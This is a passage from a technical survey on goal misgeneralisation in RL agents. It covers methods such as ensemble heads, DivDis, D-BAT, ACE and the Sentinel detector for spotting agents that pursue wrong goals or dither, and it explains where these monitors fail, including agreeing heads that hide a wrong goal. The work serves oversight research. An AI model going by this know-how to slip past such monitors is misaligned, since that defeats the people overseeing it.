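Ramanauskas and Şimşek started from another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, in which agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. The original agents reliably went for the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek simplified the maze so that training took 40 minutes on a GPU instead of 40 hours. They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line and tested each on the same 1,000 mazes.

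Most of these agents also strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, and several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same 100 agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem. Most remained fully capable. A trained agent typically took about four steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent that moved at random. Even an agent without a preference could reach an object quickly, so having no stable preference between two goals does not imply dithering.

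The main explanation is how the agents receive colour. An image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow appears in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either one. On a black background, an agent that uses only the red grid can detect a yellow gem but not a green line, so it goes for the gem. An agent that uses the green grid can detect both, and the line has the shape it trained on.

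To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed the background textures, which were unevenly spread across the three grids, and trained 100 new agents. Given a choice between a red and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. Their preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The colour grids therefore explain much of that variation, but not all of it. Agents trained to reach a red line on a black background, which appears in only one grid, still split when choosing between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

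How often a new seed changes the goal depends on which objects the test offers. A new seed seldom changes it when the choice is between the red line and the yellow gem, but often does when the choice is between the green line and the gem. Some differences between seeds are very rare. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

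These frequencies determine how useful an ensemble can be. If a fraction q of retrained policies pursue one goal and the rest pursue another, the chance that K independently trained policies include both goals is

1 − q^K − (1 − q)^K

| Share of policies with the rarer goal | Chance that five policies include both goals | Chance that ten policies include both goals |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 99.8% |
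| 20% | 67% | 89% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 2% |

Five policies are usually enough to show disagreement when the data leave two goals about equally likely. When training strongly favours one goal, even ten policies will probably all pursue it. If that goal is the wrong one, their agreement will look like a sign of safety.

Heads that share a trunk will probably do worse than these figures, which assume that each policy starts from its own random weights. An agent may well come to rely on the red or green grid in its first layers, where the network turns pixels into features. Those layers belong to the trunk, so every head would have the same reliance unless the trunk carried both colours forward, as the first layers presumably did in agents without a strong preference between red and green lines.

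### What the training history determines

Brown and Young (2026) varied what the agents trained on rather than varying the seed. The study used 12 agents that learned to reach a single object and 96 that went on to learn a second. The agents' preferences between unfamiliar pairs of objects were fairly consistent, and the study also traced where those preferences came from.

Shape generally mattered more than colour, and the cross mattered most. For example, an agent trained to reach a red cross later preferred crosses of any colour to red objects of any shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found roughly the opposite, even though both studies trained image-based agents in small mazes with the same algorithm. The objects and their colours differed between the studies, so neither result gives a general rule about which feature an agent will follow.

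Early goals also persisted. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent relied more heavily on that feature and learned less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross preferred red more strongly, and crosses much less strongly, than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the final preferences considerably.

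Brown and Young then built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. The model gives each colour and shape a value and simulates how these values change as training rewards the agent for reaching its goal. They fitted 57 settings to data from 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. The model identified the preferred object in 79% to 88% of the clear cases, depending on how they treated episodes in which the agent reached neither object. These percentages are for the data used in fitting, but the model's overall error was almost as low on held-out training histories. A version that used only the last stage of training did clearly worse.

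This predictability is a problem for an ensemble whose members all have the same training history. If the history largely determines the goal, the members will tend to learn the same goal, right or wrong. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so they did not measure how much the goal varies for a given history. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that the variation ranges from very small to an even split. Heads added to a finished policy can differ even less, because the trunk's features already reflect all of its training, including goals from earlier stages.

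### When disagreement can reveal a wrong goal

Together, these studies suggest three requirements. The heads' features must contain whatever distinguishes the intended goal from the one the policy learned instead. The heads must resolve the ambiguity in the training data differently from one another. And the agent must be in a state where the two goals require different actions.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives a definition that helps with the last of these. For a level θ, let V_R(π, θ) be the reward that policy π can expect under the intended goal R, and V_S(π, θ) the reward under a substitute goal S. The level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the substitute is also best for the intended goal:

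argmax_π V_S(π, θ) ⊆ argmax_π V_R(π, θ)

A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the substitute goal does clearly worse on the intended goal. The original CoinRun levels are non-distinguishing, because an agent that reaches the far right gets the coin. A level with the coin in the middle is distinguishing, because an agent can reach the far right without touching the coin.

The same paper proves that a few distinguishing levels in training may not be enough. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and training stops once the policy is within ε of the best possible average. If the share of distinguishing levels is no greater than ε, a policy that always pursues the substitute can still meet this standard. For example, if 1% of levels are distinguishing, ignoring the coin lowers the average reward by at most 0.01. The result shows that such a policy is possible, not that training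 will produce it. But it also applies to heads trained on reward, which could all settle on the same substitute.

The individual state matters for a monitor, because even a distinguishing level contains many states in which both goals call for the same action. Suppose the coin is 10 cells to the agent's right and the wall is 30. Two heads have learned to seek the coin and two to seek the wall. At the start, all four give "right" a probability of 0.95, and disagreement is zero. Once the agent has passed the coin, the coin-seeking heads give "right" only 0.05, and disagreement rises to 0.71 bits. If the coin is on a ledge, disagreement may rise slightly earlier, when the coin-seeking heads start to favour jumping.

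The lack of an early warning does no harm in this example, because every action before the coin serves both goals. It would be dangerous if the goals first required different actions at an irreversible step. Heads that predict returns might warn earlier, since a head that predicts a reward at the coin and one that predicts it at the wall can give different estimates long before the actions they rank highest differ. None of the studies here tested this.

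The features of the agent in Trinh and colleagues' study probably didn't include the coin. Even if they had, the heads could still have agreed on the wall, because nothing in the original levels favoured the coin over the wall.

Someone who adds heads to a finished policy can change how the heads resolve the ambiguity, but can't change the policy's features and usually can't choose the states it will meet. Different random seeds don't reliably make the heads resolve the ambiguity differently, so some researchers deliberately make learners pursue different answers. *CoinRun* (2023), for example, proposes learning several hypotheses about the reward.

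## Training heads to disagree on purpose

When several rules fit the training data equally well, ordinary training tends to select the simplest one, often in every head. The heads' uncertainty is then no help in finding errors. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that when a model has learned a shortcut, its uncertainty also depends on the shortcut, so it can be highly confident where it is wrong.

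Some researchers therefore train the heads with an added penalty. The heads still have to fit the labelled training data, but they are penalised for giving the same answers on observations from the new setting that aren't labelled with the right answer.

### Two heads and a moved coin

Suppose one action head for CoinRun has learned "go right" and another has learned "go to the coin". On the original levels, the coin is always to the agent's right, so suppose both heads give "right" a probability of 0.95. Each then has a training loss of −log₂ 0.95 = 0.07 bits per step, and the labelled data doesn't favour either rule. The table shows what happens when someone moves the coin to the agent's left, with uncertainties in bits.

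| Position of the coin | "Right" from the go-right head | "Right" from the coin head | Within-head uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the right | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0 |
| To the left | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Each head is as confident as before, so neither head's confidence would reveal a problem, but their disagreement would. Getting the coin head is hard, since two heads that start from different random weights may both learn "go right".

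### DivDis: making the answers independent

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, put several heads on a shared trunk and train the trunk and heads together. Their method, DivDis, minimises the sum of three terms:

1. The ordinary loss, which makes every head predict the labels on the training data.
2. A penalty on the mutual information between each pair of heads' answers to the unlabelled data.
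3. An optional regulariser, which keeps each head's overall mix of answers close to a mix the designer chooses. Without it, a head could give the same answer to every new input.

For the penalty, let q_ij(a, b) be the average of p_i(a | x) · p_j(b | x) over the unlabelled inputs, and q_i(a) the average of p_i(a | x). Then

I_ij = Σ_a Σ_b q_ij(a, b) · log₂( q_ij(a, b) / (q_i(a) · q_j(b)) )

DivDis uses mutual information differently from the disagreement measure. A monitor calculates disagreement for one observation, and a high value means the heads differ. DivDis calculates mutual information across many observations, and a low value means one head's answers don't help to predict the other's.

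Suppose two heads predict whether the agent is about to get a reward. In the original levels, reaching the wall and reaching the coin coincide, so only the first two rows of this table occur in training.

| Situation | Wall head | Coin head |
|---|---|---|
| At the wall and at the coin | Reward | Reward |
| At neither | No reward | No reward |
| At the wall only | Reward | No reward |
| At the coin only | No reward | Reward |

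If the unlabelled data contain all four situations equally often, two wall heads have a mutual information of 1 bit, because each one's answer determines the other's. A wall head and a coin head have 0 bits, so the penalty favours that pair. It also penalises a head that disagrees with the wall head in every new situation just by reversing its answer. Such a head still relies only on the wall, and its mutual information with the wall head is again 1 bit.

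The penalty works less well for heads that choose actions. A head that always goes right gives a constant answer, which shares no mutual information with any other head's answer, so two identical go-right heads would incur no penalty. The regulariser could make them differ if the designer asked for equal shares of left and right, but it would also penalise the go-right head in the pair the designer wants. These points are derived from the formulas, as Lee and colleagues tested only classifiers.

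After training, DivDis selects one head. It ranks the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ, a person labels the top few, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. Randomly chosen inputs could also be used, but more of them would need labels. Alternatively, a person could look at which part of a training image each head relies on and judge which part is relevant. A monitor could skip this stage and keep all the heads, since it needs their disagreement.

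Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. In training, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, so the background predicted the label perfectly. On the combination of bird and background where each method did worst, DivDis with two heads was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two. Using the same kind of labels as DivDis to choose the better member of the ordinary ensemble raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, so most of the gain came from training the heads to differ. But DivDis had extra information, because it also trained on unlabelled photographs in which birds and backgrounds were mixed.

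### D-BAT: making the answers opposite

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, use complete networks instead of heads. They train one network normally, then train another to fit the same labels while disagreeing with it on the unlabelled data. With two possible answers, 0 and 1, their method, D-BAT, adds this penalty for each unlabelled input:

A(x) = −log( p₁(0 | x) · p₂(1 | x) + p₁(1 | x) · p₂(0 | x) )

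The sum inside the logarithm is the chance that the two networks' answers differ when each is sampled independently. For two go-right heads, this chance is 2 · 0.95 · 0.05 = 0.095, which gives a penalty of 3.40 bits. If the coin is on the left, the chance for a go-right head and a coin head is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and the penalty falls to 0.14 bits.

In one experiment, each of ten handwritten digits had its own colour in training but random colours in testing. An ordinary network got 12.3% right, barely better than guessing, while the better of two D-BAT networks got 90.2%. In a harder experiment, each image joined a digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and only the photograph predicted the label in testing. D-BAT raised accuracy from 50.0% to 73.3%, but only to 58.0% when the unlabelled photographs showed neither cars nor trucks. The researchers picked the better network using labelled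 examples in which the shortcut no longer worked.

Pagliardini and colleagues also measured confidence, which matters more for a monitor. They trained ensembles of four networks on five classes of photograph, used five other classes as unlabelled data, and tested on a different collection of images. Ordinary ensembles often gave their answer a probability above 0.9, whereas most of the D-BAT ensembles' probabilities were below 0.7. Forced disagreement can therefore carry over to images outside the unlabelled set. Accuracy on the familiar classes was 91.2% with D-BAT and 92% without.

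The two teams disagree about which penalty is right. Lee and colleagues object to rewarding opposite answers, because a head can produce them from the same feature. Pagliardini and colleagues reply that the right rule sometimes contradicts the shortcut on every unlabelled example. The right rule then has the highest possible mutual information with the shortcut, so DivDis would steer heads away from it.

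Both objections hold, but for different data. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) retested both methods in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, using the images that join digits to cars and trucks. D-BAT did best when the digit and the photograph always indicated different answers, and DivDis did best when they did so half the time. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the data departed from a method's best condition. On other image collections, using the second-best choice of architecture and pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points.

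Neither condition fits CoinRun well, because the coin and the wall call for the same action in many states even after the coin has moved. Suppose the coin is to the left in half of the unlabelled observations. The coin head then has an average D-BAT penalty of 1.77 bits when paired with a go-right head. A head that recognised the new levels by some irrelevant detail and went left in all of them would have a penalty of only 0.14 bits, so training would favour it. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which arises when it is easier to recognise new data than to learn an alternative feature.

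### ACE and its CoinRun result

ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), a proprietary method from Aligned AI, trains heads to disagree on only some of the unlabelled data. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for binary classifiers. The designer sets the minimum share of unlabelled examples on which the heads should disagree. At each step, the algorithm finds the examples where head 1 is most likely to predict 0 and head 2 to predict 1, and those where the reverse is most likely. It then trains the heads to make these disagreements more confident. With 100 examples and a minimum of 10%, it would use five of each kind, without pushing the heads to disagree on the other 90.

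Across six datasets, ACE with a minimum of 10% beat DivDis and D-BAT when the rules conflicted on 10% of examples. With a minimum of 50%, it did poorly whenever the true share of conflicting examples was lower. Daniels and colleagues could often infer this share from the loss on held-out data, but they call their threshold somewhat ad hoc. The comparison used the true test labels to match heads to rules, so it measures how good the heads were without testing how easily someone could choose between them.

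*CoinRun*, by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, describes an earlier test of ACE on an agent that plays the game of that name, but doesn't give the algorithm. The researchers started with a standard agent's training data, labelled by whether each situation earned a reward. Each example consisted of the last two images and a bar showing the agent's action. The agent then explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly by going right. The researchers saved the first 50 steps of each level, at most 2,500 in total, but no rewards.

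ACE used these data to produce two hypotheses about the reward, one that gave high scores for reaching the right-hand end and one that gave them for reaching the coin. The researchers then tested two agents. A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two hypotheses and needed no human input. For the other agent, a person looked at one typical high-scoring image for each hypothesis and picked the correct hypothesis. That agent then trained for 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward. The table gives the results on 50,000 levels.

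| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random choice of moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, hypothesis chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The paper describes this as more than a four-fold improvement, but that compares the agents' margins over random moves, which were 16.2 percentage points for the ACE agent and 3.6 for the standard agent. The ACE agent's success rate was 12.6 points higher than the standard agent's, and it still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The paper gives no score for an agent trained on moved coins with the true reward, so it's unclear how many of the remaining coins an agent could have reached.

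Some of the gain could also come from the extra practice on the new levels. But practice alone wouldn't easily explain one example in the paper, where the ACE agent turns back for a coin while the standard agent keeps jumping against the wall. Still, these are the developers' own results, and the title's claim to have solved goal misgeneralisation is too strong.

The experiment used the hypotheses to retrain the agent, not to monitor it. Used as a monitor, two heads that predicted reward from the current images would disagree at the coin or at the wall, but not on the way. If the agent jumped over the coin without touching it, they would first disagree at the wall, which is as late as the requests for help in Trinh and colleagues' study.

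The test closest to monitoring in Daniels and colleagues' work was detecting measurement tampering, where a model has to distinguish outcomes that are really good from ones that only look good because someone tampered with the sensors. Measured by area under the ROC curve, ACE came within one percentage point of the best specialised method on one dataset and trailed it on the other. The researchers gave ACE some help by building in the knowledge that tampering never happened when the outcome was really good.

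### Pushing gradients or functions apart

Other methods make heads differ without choosing which examples they should disagree on. Teney and colleagues penalise pairs of heads whose gradients point in the same direction. Each gradient shows how a head's top score would change if each trunk feature changed slightly, so the penalty encourages the heads to depend on different features. The penalty requires no unlabelled data.

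Pagliardini and colleagues tried this method with two heads on images that each joined two digits, one easier to learn from than the other. With settings that sacrificed some accuracy on the training task, the heads still didn't learn either digit's rule very well. With settings that kept accuracy high, they improved only marginally on the harder digit. Their explanation is that two networks can have gradients at right angles and still encode the same information. Lee and colleagues found that the method did no better than an ordinary ensemble on the bird photographs. Both teams were testing a competitor to their own method and used only two heads, whereas Teney and colleagues used up to 96.

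Repulsive last-layer ensembles are the cheapest of these designs and fit most easily onto a finished policy. Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024), in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, freeze a trained trunk, add ten linear heads, and penalise the heads for being similar. The similarity of two heads is

k(f_i, f_j) = exp( −‖f_i − f_j‖ / ν )

where f_i lists head i's outputs on a set of chosen inputs and ν sets how quickly the penalty fades with distance. This compares what the heads predict, not their weights, because networks with very different weights can compute the same function.

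Forcing heads to differ on the training data creates false uncertainty where the answer is known. Steger and colleagues instead force them to differ on unlabelled images from another collection or on training images cut into patches and shuffled, which destroys the shapes.

One experiment tested whether disagreement between ensemble members could distinguish ambiguous digits, which were in the training data, from unfamiliar images such as clothing. A policy monitor similarly has to tell a harmless tie between actions from a new situation. The area under the ROC curve was 0.939 for five full networks, 0.962 for ten heads without repulsion, and 0.995 when the heads repelled each other on images of handwritten characters. Repulsion on the training data instead gave 0.954, which was worse than no repulsion. A method that ignored the heads and measured how unusual the trunk's features were scored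 highest, at 0.9996.

The penalty makes these heads differ, but it doesn't push each one towards a coherent alternative goal. Their disagreement is therefore stronger evidence of an unfamiliar situation than of a conflict between two goals.

The design is still in use, though neither of the two examples here involves a policy. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, reports that it ran faster on small embedded processors than the other uncertainty methods he tested. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses a related repulsive ensemble in a classifier.

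### Obstacles to using these methods on a policy

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all need observations from the new setting, and the useful ones are those where following the coin and following the wall give different answers. Anyone who can collect these in advance has already partly foreseen the shift. Otherwise the agent has to run in the new setting before the heads can learn from it, which is dangerous if its first mistake could be irreversible. The 2,500 steps used in *CoinRun* suggest that a small amount of data can be enough. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a method that needs no separate unlabelled data, but it is for classifiers.

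The training data may also fit more rules than there are heads. An agent could have learned to reach the wall, the highest ledge or the last enemy, and two heads can represent only two of these. Lee and colleagues showed that 20 linear heads could cover the full range of rules that fit a simple two-dimensional problem, but on images Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from using more than two heads. With ACE, the number of possible patterns of disagreement grows quickly as heads are added. F heads with two possible answers each can disagree in 2^F − 2 ways, which gives 2 patterns for two heads and 30 for five.

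If no head has learned the intended rule or anything close to it, choosing the best head can't solve the problem. But a monitor could still give a useful warning if one of those heads disagreed with the policy at the right moment, even though its own rule is wrong.

Heads trained to disagree will also disagree about harmless things. Daniels and colleagues warn that heads may use unrelated features to differ, as long as they still fit the labelled data. If the new levels had a different background, for example, one head might learn to change its answer whenever that background appeared. The alarm would then sound throughout the new levels, even where the coin was still at the wall.

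It might help to train a second pair of heads for comparison, using held-out original levels as the unlabelled data. Their disagreement would show how much disagreement the training method produces even when the levels come from the original set. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) bases a statistical test on a similar idea, using classifiers trained to fit known data and disagree on new data.

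A frozen trunk causes a more basic problem, because no penalty can make a head use a feature that the trunk has discarded. The trunk of the agent that Trinh and colleagues studied has probably discarded the coin. Steger and colleagues say their approach depends on a trunk that keeps different inputs apart, and they recommend training methods that encourage this, but a finished policy may not have been trained that way. DivDis avoids the problem by training the trunk along with the heads, and D-BAT by training a new network, but retraining the policy itself in either way would change the behaviour that the heads are supposed to monitor.

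A designer could instead give the monitor its own trunk and train it with two disagreeing heads. At the earlier sizes of 10 million weights per trunk and 100,000 per head, the policy and monitor together would need 20.3 million multiply-adds per decision. That is twice the compute of the policy alone and well under half the 50.5 million for five full networks. However, this design gives up most of the compute saving that made an ensemble head attractive.

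## Recognising dithering over time

Even when the heads have learned to disagree, their outputs at a single step can't show that an agent is dithering. Suppose an agent reaches a fork with two equally short routes and gives each a probability of 0.5, so its uncertainty is 1 bit, the maximum for two actions. If it happens to step right and then gives "right" a probability of 0.95 on every later step, it has made a choice. If it keeps giving both directions 0.5, it will wander. Because the readings at the fork are the same in both cases, we can distinguish them only by looking at later steps.

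An agent can also dither without any uncertainty. In the two-cell loop from Howard's catalogue, the agent moves without hesitation but makes no progress. A neural policy would do much the same if it gave "right" a probability of 0.95 in one cell and "left" 0.95 in the next. If all the heads agreed with it, within-head uncertainty and disagreement between heads would both stay low. A monitor therefore also has to track what the agent does.

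### Measures over a window of steps

A monitor could keep the last W steps in memory and calculate four things:

- reversals, the share of moves that undo the previous move
- revisits, which show up as a low number of distinct states
- plan changes, if the monitor can read the agent's plan
- progress towards each goal the agent might have

If d_g is the length of the shortest route to a goal g, then

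progress towards g = (d_g at the start of the window − d_g at the end) / W

A value of 1 means that every step brought the agent closer, and a negative value means that it moved away.

Howard proposes similar detectors for route planners. One keeps a short list of recent positions and checks for a repeating cycle of two or three cells. Another measures how often the agent replans and how much of the plan changes each time. For example, changing "right, right, up, up" to "up, right, right, up" takes one insertion and one deletion, and two edits in a four-step plan give a change of 0.5. A third detects many rounds of planning without a move.

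Tracking whether an agent changes its plan can help explain why it is going in circles. Howard recalls a drive in the Czech Republic on which the satnav kept choosing a closed motorway, so the car looped through the same roads. The plan never changed, so a rule that held the agent to its plan would have made the problem worse.

The table shows four constructed agents that start 10 cells from a coin on the left and 10 cells from a wall on the right. R and L stand for attempted moves right and left.

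| Ten moves | Reversals (out of 9) | Distinct cells | Progress towards the wall | Progress towards the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRRRRRRRRR | 0 | 11 | 1 | −1 |
| RRLLLRRRLL | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| RLRLRRRRRR | 4 | 7 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| RRRRRRRRRR, against an obstacle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the coin is the intended goal, the agent in the top row is confidently misgeneralising. The agent that makes no progress and reverses three times is dithering. The agent that paces before setting off, rather like the Sokoban network described earlier, reverses more often but still makes progress. The agent at the obstacle makes no progress, but it isn't dithering.

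The pacing agent returns to its starting point after four moves, so over a window of that length it looks like it is dithering. A longer window avoids this false alarm but takes longer to detect real dithering.

A progress measure also depends on having the right list of goals, because an agent pursuing a goal missing from the list will seem aimless. Even with a complete list, the measure can mislead if the agent pursues something it can't reach. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where it earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Keys were scarce in training. When they became plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all. Occasionally, it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys shown in its inventory in the corner of the screen. That agent persistently pursued a wrong goal, but a progress measure alone would have classed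 it as dithering.

### Sentinel

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) divides robot failures into two kinds that nearly match dithering and confident misgeneralisation. Its monitor, Sentinel, has one detector for erratic behaviour and another for robots that act steadily but don't complete the task.

The robots run diffusion policies, which turn random noise into a planned sequence of actions. The policy plans h actions, carries out the first k, and then plans again from a new observation, so consecutive plans overlap by h − k time steps. For example, if h is 16 and k is 8, consecutive plans overlap by 8 time steps.

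Comparing a single plan with the next would be misleading. A robot that can pass an obstacle on either side may draw "left" once and "right" the next time by chance. The detector for erratic behaviour, STAC, instead draws many plans at each point and compares their distributions over the shared moments. Its score after n comparisons is

η = Σ_i D(π_i, π′_{i+1}), with i running from 1 to n

where π_i is the distribution from plan i for those moments, π′_{i+1} is the distribution from the next plan for the same moments, and D is a statistical distance that is zero when the two match. Because the score adds up over the run, STAC can detect jitter that is too slight to stand out at any one step. It raises an alarm when the score passes the 95th percentile of scores from successful runs in familiar conditions. Agia and colleagues used 50 such runs for each simulated task and 10 for the real one.

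A simplified version with two actions shows what the score responds to. Take D to be the change in the probability of "right" from one plan to the next:

| Probability of "right" in five successive plans | Total change |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 | 3.6 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that hesitates once and then commits gets a low score, and one that keeps changing its preferred action gets a high score. But an agent that stays evenly split between actions scores zero, even though it would waver if it sampled a new action from that split each time. This follows from the formula, and the researchers did not test it. Measuring within-head uncertainty or counting reversals could catch this case.

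The other detector is a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. It receives a video of the camera images so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. It writes out its reasoning, then outputs "ok" or "failure". GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond. Agia and colleagues consider this acceptable because steady failures seldom need urgent intervention. That may be true of a stalled robot, but a policy with a wrong goal could do something irreversible in 14 seconds.

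The researchers tested Sentinel on three simulated tasks and a real one. In simulation, a robot pushed a T-shaped block in one task, and two mobile robots closed a box in another and covered an object in the third. In the real task, a robot pushed a chair. To create unfamiliar situations, they changed the size and proportions of the objects or put them in positions that the demonstrations hadn't included.

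On the block-pushing task, STAC was the only method to exceed 90% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of failures and successes classified correctly. The variance of the policy's sampled actions was a poor detector of failure because successful runs often had high variance too. This supports the point about the fork, since a wide spread of possible actions didn't mean the robot was about to fail.

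The next table compares the detectors on a set of erratic failures in the box task and on the chair task. False alarms are the share of successful runs that triggered a warning.

| Detector | Box: failures detected | Box: false alarms | Chair: failures detected | Chair: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of sampled actions | 26% | 4% | 60% | 10% |
| STAC alone | 99% | 6% | 80% | 10% |
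| Video model alone | 77% | 9% | 90% | 0% |
| Both together | 100% | 13% | 100% | 10% |

On the box task, adding the video model to STAC caught one more failure in a hundred but doubled the false alarms, which lowered overall accuracy from 96% to 91%. The chair results come from only ten successes and ten failures, so each run counts for 10 percentage points.

The combination was much more useful on tests that mainly produced steady failures. STAC alone detected 44% of these failures. Adding the video model raised this to 93%, with a 7% rise in false alarms, so the video model must have caught at least 49% by itself. Across all the tasks, Sentinel detected over 97% of failures.

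Agia and colleagues measured whether Sentinel detected failures, not whether it identified their type, but their figures allow a rough estimate of the latter. STAC missed 1% of the erratic failures on the box task and 56% of the failures in the steady sets. If both types were equally common, a failed run without a STAC alarm would be a steady failure about 98% of the time, while one with an alarm would be erratic only about 69% of the time. These percentages combine different test sets, and some of the failures in the steady sets may have been erratic. Still, the absence of an alarm seems to indicate the type of failure more reliably than an alarm does.

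Steady failure is also a broader category than confident misgeneralisation. It includes a robot that confidently puts an object in the wrong place and one that stalls or drifts off because its policy keeps producing nearly the same output. The researchers acknowledge that their two categories may not cover every failure and that Sentinel detects failures as they happen instead of predicting them. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents the same Sentinel results, so the figures still reflect the video models of 2024.

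### How choosing between heads can cause dithering

Sentinel monitors a single policy. When the heads of an ensemble control the agent, the rule for choosing between them can make it waver. In this constructed example, an agent stands in the middle of a corridor with an exit 10 cells away at each end. Two of its four heads always choose left and two always choose right.

If the agent draws a new head at every step, it moves left or right with equal probability. A random walk of this kind takes 10² = 100 steps on average to reach an exit 10 cells away. If the agent instead keeps each head for m steps, it moves in strides of m cells and needs (10/m)² strides on average, provided that m divides 10. The average number of steps is then

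m · (10/m)² = 100/m

Keeping a head for five steps brings the average down to 20 steps. An agent that keeps one head for the whole episode, as in Bootstrapped DQN, leaves in 10 steps. The heads disagree equally in every case, so the dithering comes entirely from the rule for choosing between them.

Committing to one head can leave the agent stuck if that head is wrong. Suppose the right-hand exit is locked and the agent can't see this from a distance. An agent that keeps one head gets out in 10 steps in half the episodes and pushes against the locked exit forever in the other half. An agent that draws a new head at every step always gets out eventually, but it takes 310 steps on average.

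A rule that combines commitment with a check on progress does better than either. The agent follows one head until it has made no progress for 5 steps, then switches to a head that prefers another direction. In the bad case, it walks 10 steps to the locked exit, pushes for 5 steps and walks 20 steps back to the open exit, taking 35 steps in total.

### When randomness helps

In 2021, Ghosh and colleagues made a general argument for some randomness under disagreement. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) explains that an agent trained on a limited set of levels doesn't know which policy would be perfect on a new one, so the perfect policy is a hidden variable even if the agent can see the whole level. Ghosh and colleagues call this decision problem an epistemic POMDP, after the partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of acting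 without seeing everything that matters.

In a problem like this, it can be worth acting partly to learn more, as the agent at the locked exit does when it tries the door. Randomness also helps an agent that has no memory, because such an agent gives the same action probabilities whenever it returns to the same observation. If it is certain of a wrong action, it repeats the mistake on every visit, but if it gives the right action a probability of 0.5, it needs two visits on average to choose it.

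LEEP, the method Ghosh and colleagues derived from this argument, trains several policies on separate subsets of the levels and adds a penalty that encourages them to agree. Where they still disagree, LEEP in effect chooses between them at random. According to Zisselman and colleagues, it was the first method to improve substantially on unseen levels of Maze, a game in which the agent must find a goal.

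Zisselman and colleagues' own method, ExpGen, replaces the random choice with deliberate exploration. They train ten complete networks to earn reward and a separate policy, with memory, to visit as many different states as possible. The exploration policy's reward at each step is the logarithm of the distance between the current image and one of the most similar earlier images from the same episode, so the reward is higher in places that look new. On new levels, ExpGen follows the reward-seeking networks if enough of them choose the same action, and otherwise follows the exploration policy for a while.

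ExpGen works because exploring carries over to new levels better than seeking reward does. After training on 200 Maze levels, the exploration policy scored 1.7% lower on new levels than on the training levels, while the ordinary agent scored 38.8% lower.

The table gives average scores on unseen levels of four games. The ordinary agent and ExpGen's networks use the same training algorithm.

| Game | Ordinary agent | LEEP | ExpGen |
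|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| CoinRun | 8.6 | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Both methods helped in Maze and in Heist, where the agent has to find keys in a maze. LEEP did badly in several other games, but this doesn't show that randomness was harmful there. In Miner, LEEP scored only 1.9 on its training levels, compared with 11.3 for the ordinary agent, so it had hardly learned the game.

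ExpGen could itself cause a form of dithering. Its exploration policy might move the agent to a state where the ensemble agrees on going straight back. The agent would then alternate between the two states, even though the networks agree completely in one of them. Zisselman and colleagues prevent this by making each period of exploration last a random number of steps.

An agent that explores on purpose can look like one that is dithering, since both change direction without heading for a goal. Counting the distinct states each visits should help to separate them, because a good explorer keeps reaching new places. Exploration is also risky if a mistake can't be undone, as Zisselman and colleagues acknowledge. ExpGen explores only when its networks disagree, so if all ten had learned to run to the wall in CoinRun, it would follow them past the coin. The CoinRun scores above come from the standard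 game, so they don't test this.

### A maze agent with two goals

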